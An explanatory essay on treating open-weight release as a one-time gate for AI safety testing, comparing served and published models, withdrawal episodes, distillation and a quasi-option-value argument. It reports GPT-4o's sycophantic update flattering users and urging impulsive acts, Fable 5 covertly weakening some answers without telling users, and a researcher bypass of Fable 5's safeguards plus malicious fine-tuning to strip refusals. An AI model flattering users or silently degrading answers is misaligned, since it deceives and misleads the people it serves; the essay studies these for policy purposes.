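# Open-Weight Release as a One-Time Gate for AI Safety Testing

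## What single-gate testing assumes

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The company then decides whether to release the model, and that decision is the gate. Under single-gate testing, a company or a regulator tests a model once, before release, and relies on the result from then on. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls evaluation before deployment the dominant paradigm for AI systems, but argues that it cannot fully predict how a system will behave once people use it.

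How much a single test can settle depends on how the company releases the model. A company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers and offers over the internet, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded as a file. A single test before release therefore seems to suit downloadable models, because it comes at the last point where the developer can still change or withhold them. The main objection is that people keep modifying a downloaded model and the world around it keeps changing, so the risk may become very different from what the testers measured.

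### Weights, and two ways to release a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly these units are connected. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a very large set of examples. The weights encode what the model has learned and so determine how it behaves, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in its 2024 report on open-weight models. Anyone who has a leading model's weights and the computers to run it can skip a development process that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

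The developer of a served model keeps the weights private and runs the model on its computers. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, typically on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

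People often call such models "open source", which overstates what the releases include. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. They identify the weights as the part that matters for governance, because people need them to repurpose a model. There are also options between serving a model and publishing its weights. For example, some providers let customers train a private version of a served model without handing over the weights.

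A served model normally reaches the public inside a larger system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system can also include filters that block dangerous requests. A developer can also publish filters alongside open weights, but the user can switch them off.

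Developers have several reasons to publish weights anyway. Some research on how models work needs the weights themselves, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep its records there. Smaller firms and poorer countries can build on a model they could not afford to train, which adds competition in a market that a few companies dominate. Users also become less dependent on the provider. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), describes open weights as a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) used open-weight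 models for 22 of the 25 it compared, partly because a served model may change without notice and spoil a comparison over time. Publishing weights can also be part of a business. Axios, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), reported that Thinking Machines is concentrating on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks; the company published the weights of its model Inkling and lets customers adapt it on the company's platform. Users' independence from the provider also worries safety researchers, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights from people who misuse them.

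### What a pre-release test measures

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure how much a model could add to what a malicious person can already do. Biology and cyberattacks are the usual examples.

Nobody can run the real experiment in biology, so testers rely on substitutes. They may ask the model expert questions, give it realistic tasks that require it to apply what it knows, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with the model and without it, for example with only the internet. The developer then compares the results with thresholds it wrote down in advance. Anthropic uses two in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model and its tests. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it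 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Cyber tests come closer to real-world conditions. AISI uses a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking cryptography, which range in difficulty from a technically minded beginner's level to that of someone with more than ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each. AISI also builds simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Even a careful test like this produces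 results that someone has to interpret. The runs alone did not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to sustain a long plan, and the simulated network had no human defenders.

Testers can often report only that they cannot rule out a danger. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. In September, it concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model did reach that level, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without human direction. OpenAI still released the model, after strengthening the protections around it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did much the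 same in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Companies can respond this way when they serve a model themselves, but mostly not when they publish its weights, because their protections do not bind the people who download it.

Any test result also depends on what the testers did to the model, and three terms recur here.

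Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer of medical software might fine-tune a model on radiological images, and a malicious user might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper agents without changing its weights. In the experiments in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolding raised the average score of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.488 to 0.750. Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 0.761 to 0.871.

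Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, more attempts, scaffolding or fine-tuning. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI made no special effort to elicit capabilities from the open-weight models in its cyber tests, and it warns that its results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

### The four conditions

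Single-gate testing works as intended only if four things are true.

1. *Discreteness*: release happens at one moment.
2. *Finality*: once the release has happened, nobody can revisit it.
3. *Sameness*: what the testers tested is what people use.
4. *Persistence*: the risk that the testers measured stays valid afterwards.

Posting a letter satisfies all four assumptions. The writer checks the letter for mistakes and then drops it into the box, which takes a moment and cannot be undone. The recipient reads exactly the text that the writer checked, and a letter without spelling mistakes will not develop any later. The only check that makes sense is therefore one careful reading before posting.

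None of these assumptions holds for a restaurant. The owner may open for friends first, then for dinner, then for lunch as well. The authorities can close the restaurant at any time. Inspectors come back because the cooks and the menu change, and because a refrigerator can fail even when the cooks and the menu stay the same.

When discreteness and finality hold for the release decision, the test before release matters a great deal, because later findings cannot undo the release. Sameness and persistence concern the evidence, and when they hold, the test is reliable enough to base the decision on. The first two conditions can hold without the other two, so a developer may have exactly one chance to decide and only poor evidence to guide it.

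### Served and open-weight models compared

A served model fairly clearly doesn't fit the assumption of discreteness. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and later to a wider group of defenders, while making the rest of the model more broadly available. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology. Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. In both cases, it is hard to identify a single moment of release or a single thing released. A served model doesn't fit the assumption of finality either, because the provider keeps control of the weights.

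Systems also change soon after release. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to the model's system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) relays a similar concern from Rosenthal and colleagues, who argue that validation of clinical AI often assumes a fixed model and a single trial, although the systems keep changing after hospitals adopt them.

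These failures do limited damage in a served model because the provider can test again. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that includes this retesting. The researchers take real conversations with a model already in use, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. These estimates can inform the decision to release. After release, the researchers run the same measurements on the new model's real traffic to check the estimates. This check requires the conversations to pass through the provider's computers, so the developer of an open-weight model has no real equivalent for the copies that other people run.

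Discreteness does hold for open weights, because publishing them is one identifiable step, even if the developer widens access gradually beforehand. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access first, then widening access through an API, and publishing the weights last. Finality also holds, but only for the decision to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI together with Z.AI, observes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

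Sameness is harder to judge. The published file never changes, whereas a served model might, but users can modify the file before running it. Tse and colleagues conclude that testers should judge a served model as the provider actually runs it, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that a worst-case assessment of open weights has to include malicious fine-tuning. Some developers already try this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its biology and cyber tests on them. The company then concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk to what existing open-weight models already pose. Sameness holds well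 enough if testers have covered the modifications that matter, but it is disputed whether they can. The Singapore Consensus says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

| Condition | Served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Fails: access widens in stages and the product keeps changing | Holds: publication of the weights is one step |
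| Finality | Fails: the provider can change or withdraw the model | Holds for publication, though not for a decision to hold back |
| Sameness | Fails over time, but the provider can retest | Disputed: the file stays fixed, but users can modify it |
| Persistence | Fails over time, but the provider can retest and respond | Disputed: new methods and a changing world may alter the risk |

A single release decision matters most when release is a distinct event that can't be undone, and open-weight release fits both conditions best. It is less certain that the test evidence is adequate, and especially that it will stay valid. A developer can fine-tune its own model as an attacker would, but only with the data, scaffolding and budget available before release. People may still be running the weights years later with better data and scaffolding and larger budgets. The risk could also fall if defences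 improve or stronger models make this one irrelevant. It remains unclear whether a test at release can leave enough margin for changes that nobody has yet seen.

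## Served models can be changed or withdrawn; published weights cannot

Finality, the second of the four conditions, depends on what a developer can still do after release. The provider of a served model keeps many powers, because every request passes through computers that it controls or rents. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of these powers, and a few pass to other people.

### What a developer gives up

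| Control | Served model | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | The provider switches it off for everyone | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working |
| Patching the model | The provider replaces it, and all users get the new version | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one |
| Monitoring use | The provider can inspect requests and replies | The developer sees nothing by default, though a company that runs the model for others may see some use |
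| Banning users | The provider can check who its customers are and close accounts | Nobody needs an account to run a copy |
| Adding classifiers | The provider places them between the user and the model | Each user decides whether to run any |

The classifiers in the last row are smaller AI systems that act as filters on requests and replies.

A provider that monitors its traffic can notice a new way of misusing the model, close the accounts involved, and train a classifier to detect the method. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5, although some customers disliked the change. The developer of an open-weight model cannot respond in these ways and has far fewer ways to find out that something has gone wrong. It still learns from published research and news reports, but it can usually apply those lessons only to its next model.

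A licence can forbid harmful uses of published weights, but NTIA notes that such terms are hard to enforce. Even people who disagree about whether developers should publish weights agree that they cannot take them back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for companies that publish or host open-weight models, set out the benefits of openness at length in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They still call the release of weights irreversible. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, made the same point in July 2026 while denying that it had ever sought a ban on open-weight models.

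### OpenAI reverses an update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the repair. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was gone five days after its rollout started.

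OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The sycophancy became clear within days of real use. OpenAI could reverse the update because it still controlled the model, although this did not help anyone who had already followed bad advice that weekend.

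### A government forces a withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped to attack the safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, looking for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

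On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

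The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It tested several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

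Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models came back. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the one technique that Amazon reported, and the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

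Whether or not the directive was justified, it stopped people from using the model. A similar order for an open-weight model could stop the developer from distributing the weights and could bind companies within reach of US law, but it could not stop people elsewhere from using the copies they already had.

In this case, Anthropic thought withdrawing the model was a mistake but did so because the law required it. A provider's ability to switch off a served model offers little protection if the provider sees no reason to use that ability and nobody can compel it to.

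### OpenAI delays an open-weight release

Less than three months after reversing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already postponed the release in June 2025, citing an unexpected research result. In July, the week before the planned launch, he postponed it again, saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, OpenAI's research head, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." Deprecating a model means retiring it, which providers routinely do with older served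 models.

OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025, after testing the larger model by fine-tuning it as an attacker might. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could do the same after release, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If users had discovered a serious fault in it, OpenAI could have published a better version but couldn't have replaced the copies people already had.

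The two episodes differ in more than reversibility. A flattering chatbot is a very different danger from a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI might well have been cautious about a kind of release it had not tried for years. Still, OpenAI gave irreversibility as its reason for the extra checks on gpt-oss, and its behaviour was consistent with that. It did those checks before releasing the model, whereas it launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts and fixed it within days.

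### Many gates, each open to revision

The provider of a served model keeps making release decisions for as long as it offers the model. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new training, so a test of the original version would have been five updates out of date. A provider can also change the system prompt, the tools, the classifiers or the rules about who gets access without changing the weights.

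Fable 5 went through most of these changes in twelve weeks. The first came a day after launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model had been giving deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but agreed to make the restriction visible after researchers protested. The model was suspended two days later and returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier.

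On 7 August, Anthropic also replaced its biology classifier. Requests that this classifier blocks go to a less capable model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced these cases by about 85%. On 1 September the company released Fable 5.1 and adjusted its safety interventions again, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The tests from June had therefore been run on an older model with older filters.

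Some of these revisions loosen the safeguards and can therefore raise the risk. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. When it narrowed the biology classifier, it was in effect deciding to release more of the model's abilities, and it had to check again that the classifier would still catch harmful and dual-use requests. A regulator who examined only the original launch would have missed that decision.

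The prospect of later revision also affects what a provider is willing to launch. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, rather than delay the model by weeks or months to wait for a more precise classifier. A provider can start with a crude, strict filter and refine it once the model is in use. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this, because users can switch the filter off.

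Users can be harmed when a provider changes or withdraws a model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* relays complaints that Fable 5 had got worse after its return, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. Businesses that had built the model into their products lost it without warning in June.

### Copies, large models and theft

A developer can partly withdraw published weights by asking a hosting site to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer and the site can together stop further downloads from that site, but they cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can share them. Some developers don't depend on a hosting site. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another rather than from a central server. People could still download Mixtral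 that way if it were removed from Hugging Face.

Removing a model from a hosting site can still limit its use. In comments to NTIA, the code-hosting company GitHub pointed out that most material on the public internet stays obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only if people discover it and popular platforms help spread it. Removing a little-known modified model may end most of its use, but removing a famous model with millions of downloads would achieve much less.

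A model's size also affects how far its use can be controlled after release. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Nobody can realistically stop people from running models like these at home or in a small office. The largest open-weight models need much more hardware, so most people have to run them in a commercial data centre, and NTIA suggests that this affects how well takedown requests work. Developers could arrange some monitoring with a company such as Together, which specialises in running models and knows which ones its customers use, but a cloud company that only rents out machines may not know.

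These arrangements could restore some of the control the developer gave up. But they only work if hosting companies in many countries cooperate, and they don't affect a government or a large firm with its own processors. They will also cover fewer models as hardware gets cheaper.

Developers could also try to keep the ability to shut a model off after releasing it. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model, so that users run one part and the developer keeps the other on its servers, and locking a model to approved hardware. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part of a split model, especially if it is small, and hardware locking requires specialised machines that few people have. Neither method is open-weight release in the usual sense, and Casper and colleagues treat both as possible steps before full publication.

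Theft makes a served model more like an open-weight one. The provider can still switch off its own service, but the thief can run the stolen copy without the provider's filters and will never receive its updates. Something similar happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had restricted, leaked online and became available to almost anyone. A provider can therefore fully withdraw a model only while it keeps the weights secure. A thief who keeps the copy secret will give far fewer people access than publication would, but a hostile state or a criminal group may be the kind of user that the provider's safeguards were meant to stop. Testing the model behind its filters would provide little evidence of what such a group could do with it.

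### What distillation carries away

A rival can also acquire some of a served model's abilities without stealing the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains a weaker model on the replies. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

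Anthropic had all of a provider's usual controls, but they were only partly effective. When it banned an account, a new one replaced it, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its model Kimi-K3. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and later put new classifiers in front of it, but neither step could delete replies that Moonshot had already saved. Many of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation publish the weights of their models. Some of a served model's capabilities may therefore end up in published weights that nobody can recall, without the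 original provider's safeguards.

Distillation copies less than theft does. The rival obtains replies rather than weights and must still train a model, which takes computing power. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best US models but could not make them equal. A provider can also limit the copying while a campaign is under way. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its view of how much distillation matters deserves some caution, although the agencies support the basic charge. It is unclear how much of Kimi-K3's ability comes from Fable 5.

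### A difference of kind and of degree

How sharply finality divides the two kinds of release depends on what one wants to take back.

As long as the weights are secure, the provider of a served model can end all use of it with a single decision, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Nobody can be sure of ending all use of a model whose weights have been published, although hosting companies and hardware costs may keep the number of users low.

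Serving a model and publishing its weights differ in degree in how reversible their effects are. Serving a model also has effects that the provider cannot reverse. Attackers keep the vulnerabilities they found using the model, and rivals keep the replies they collected. These effects accumulate, so a provider that withdraws a model after three days can prevent more of them than one that waits three months.

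How much a takedown helps also depends on the kind of misuse. Some harms, such as fraud, grow with the number of people who use a model for them. A takedown that stops most of those people could prevent much of the harm, although those who look for the remaining copies are probably the most determined. A biological attack might require only one capable group with one copy. Removing most copies does little against that danger, and the developer's last reliable chance to prevent access is before publication.

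## The argument for treating weight publication as a one-time gate

The argument for putting the most careful testing before publication has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a model's weights at one identifiable moment.
2. After that moment, the developer cannot correct a mistake.
3. Its last chance to act on evidence about the model therefore comes before publication.
4. It should therefore concentrate its testing and its caution there.

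### The decision and the measurement

Steps 1 to 3 concern the decision. They rest on discreteness and finality and would hold even if nobody knew how to test a model. Step 4 also concerns measurement, because heavy testing before publication is worthwhile only if sameness and persistence also hold. A developer that accepts steps 1 to 3 but distrusts its tests could reasonably conclude that it should not publish at all.

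There is some basis for such distrust. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, agrees that much depends on testing before release because released weights cannot be recalled. But the paper also cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

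Zhang wants testers to specify the attacker's skills, organisation, money and time horizon before they start. The time horizon matters especially for open weights, because an attacker can keep working on a downloaded file for years. A finding of "no significant help" means little unless the tester says who was trying and for how long.

Step 2 covers less than it seems to, because other people can still limit the damage from a mistake the developer cannot correct. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, complains that the debate often treats release as the only decision that counts. Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, points out that whoever builds a product on an open-weight model decides which data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. These controls work well against accidents and careless use, but much less well against someone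 who builds the product to cause harm. Buytaert also accepts that if a released model greatly lowered the barriers to catastrophe, nobody might have any real control left.

The last chance to act is also not always the best one. Testers may find shortly before launch that a model has dangerous knowledge of pathogens, but Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a trained model. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data may work better, but the developer has to make that choice months earlier. A developer can still decide against release at the gate, but much of the work of making a model safe to release has to happen before then.

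### Why an irreversible choice has to clear a higher bar

In the 1970s, economists worked out how irreversibility should affect a choice under uncertainty. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether a society should develop a natural area or preserve it. A society that preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but it cannot undo the cutting. If people expect to learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit, called quasi-option value, because they can still use what they learn. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) similarly showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

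Publishing weights has the same structure, since a developer can publish next year a model it withholds today. Let B be the benefit of publishing now rather than one period later. Let V be the net value of having the weights public from then on, which may turn out positive or negative. Let E be the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes.

- Publishing now is worth B + E[V].
- Waiting is worth E[max(V, 0)] if the developer learns V in the meantime, because it will then publish only if V is positive.
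- Waiting is worth max(E[V], 0) if the developer learns nothing.

The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to waiting:

E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

The quasi-option value is never negative, because a developer can ignore what it learns. If the average value of publishing is positive, the developer should publish now only if B is larger than the quasi-option value.

As an invented example, suppose the weights have a 90% chance of proving harmless, with a net benefit of 10 units, and a 10% chance of proving dangerous, with a net loss of 50. Publishing now has an average result of 9 − 5 = 4, so it looks worthwhile. But a developer that waits and finds out the truth will publish only in the harmless case, for an average result of 9. The quasi-option value is the difference, 5, so publishing now makes sense only if being early is worth more than 5 units. If waiting would expose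 only half of the dangerous cases, the average result of waiting falls to 6.5 and the quasi-option value to 2.5. If waiting would expose none, the quasi-option value is zero and any benefit from being early justifies publishing now.

The developer in this example prefers to wait even if it doesn't dislike risk, because it can use the information only if it hasn't yet published. The higher bar therefore depends on somebody learning something during the delay and on the developer being willing to cancel publication if the news is bad.

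Publishing weights can produce new information, because thousands of outsiders can examine them and find things that the developer's own staff would have missed. The standard result covers only information that arrives while the developer waits, so it gives no reason to wait for information that only publication would bring. A developer can learn some of this information before publishing by studying similar models that others have already published.

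The developer receives much of B, through customers and reputation, while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous release. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore set its standard for release too low.

### What withholding costs

A developer that withholds weights can publish them later, but doing so won't always undo the effects of withholding them. In July 2026, the hosting company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. If Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.2 until the following year, Hugging Face couldn't have used it in that investigation, although it might have managed with another open-weight model.

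Research can also suffer lasting delays. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that the training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Developers of served models also rely on refusal training, so this knowledge is useful to them as well.

The economic cost is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2021 European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and another study that projected open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that there is little research on open-weight models themselves. Both figures cover a whole way of working over many years, so they are almost no help in estimating the cost of delaying a single model by a few weeks.

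Market concentration might also cause lasting harm. Buytaert fears that if only the largest companies can meet the rules for release, everyone else will depend on a few providers whose systems they cannot inspect. Customers who have built their products around one provider may find it hard to leave, even if open-weight alternatives appear later.

In the notation above, these costs make B larger and can justify publishing despite some remaining uncertainty. People who agree on the theory can still disagree about who has to prove what. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Buytaert would default to publication. Before a government blocks a release, he wants clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that a ban would reduce the danger rather than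 shift access to another country or channel. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

The two positions are partly about different decisions, since a developer that delays its own model is taking a much milder step than a government that forbids publication. Quasi-option value favours requiring evidence first when the delay is short and someone will use it to learn, but it does not support an indefinite ban during which nobody studies the model. Such a ban would need to rest on the judgement that, given what people already know, the expected harm outweighs the benefits.

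### An illustrative calculation

The example below estimates how much better a test would have to be before an irreversible release. The numbers are invented and only show how the parts of the estimate relate to each other.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the pre-release test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the test finds the ability, the developer removes it before release. If it doesn't, the model causes 1 unit of harm a month for as long as people can use it.

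Suppose a safety test misses the danger in a model 10% of the time, and a dangerous model does 1 unit of harm per month. If the model is served, the provider notices the harm and withdraws the model after 3 months, so the expected harm is 10% × 3 = 0.3 units. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the model stays dangerous for 24 months, and the expected harm is 10% × 24 = 2.4 units. The test would have to miss the danger no more than 1.25% of the time to keep the expected harm from open weights at or below that of the served model, because 1.25% × 24 = 0.3.

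More generally, the test before publication has to be better by the same factor by which the danger lasts longer, which here is eight. That factor depends heavily on the assumptions. If the provider of the served model needs a year to notice the misuse, a miss rate of 5% is enough for the open weights. The same rate is enough if the provider still reacts within 3 months but better defences make the open weights harmless after 6. If all the harm comes from a single attack in the first week, being able to withdraw the model doesn't help, and both kinds of release need the same test.

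A miss rate of 1.25% would also be very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident of it, testers would have to try their method on about 240 known dangerous models and catch every one. Demonstrating a miss rate of 10% would take about 29. Nobody has a collection of anywhere near 240 confirmed dangerous models, so a developer that believes its test is good enough for publication is relying largely on judgement.

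So far, the example supports the single gate because it shows why accuracy before publication is so valuable. But a second danger may arise that does not exist at the gate. In this example, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds a way in month 12 to make the model dangerous, which again causes 1 unit of harm a month. For open weights, 12 months remain, so this adds 20% × 12 = 2.4 units. The provider of the served model again reacts within 3 months.

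| Expected harm, in units | Served model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that the test misses | 10% × 3 = 0.3 | 10% × 24 = 2.4 |
| Danger that appears in month 12 | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 20% × 12 = 2.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 4.8 |

The late danger causes as much expected harm as the flaw in the test, and no test of the model as released would catch it. Even if the developer reduced the test's miss rate to zero, the open weights would still cause 2.4 units of expected harm, compared with 0.9 for the served model with its mediocre test. The developer could reduce that remaining harm only by anticipating at the gate what others might do with the weights later.

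In one real case, a model gained a dangerous ability after its weights came out. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), both versions use the same base model, and every improvement came from further training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, a similar set of 869 tasks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.AI says the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected.

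A careful test of GLM-5.2 as released would have correctly reported the lower scores, but anyone who had downloaded the model already had the starting point for a much stronger attacker. The abilities of a finished model can therefore be a poor guide to what its weights make possible, even two months later. The case doesn't show that a criminal group could have done what Z.AI did, because people who downloaded the weights didn't have Z.AI's training environments, staff or computers.

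### Does staged release create more than one gate?

Developers increasingly widen access to an open-weight model in stages, which complicates step 1 of the argument, that publication happens at one moment. Casper and colleagues recommend staged access because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while access is partial and then change its safeguards or plans.

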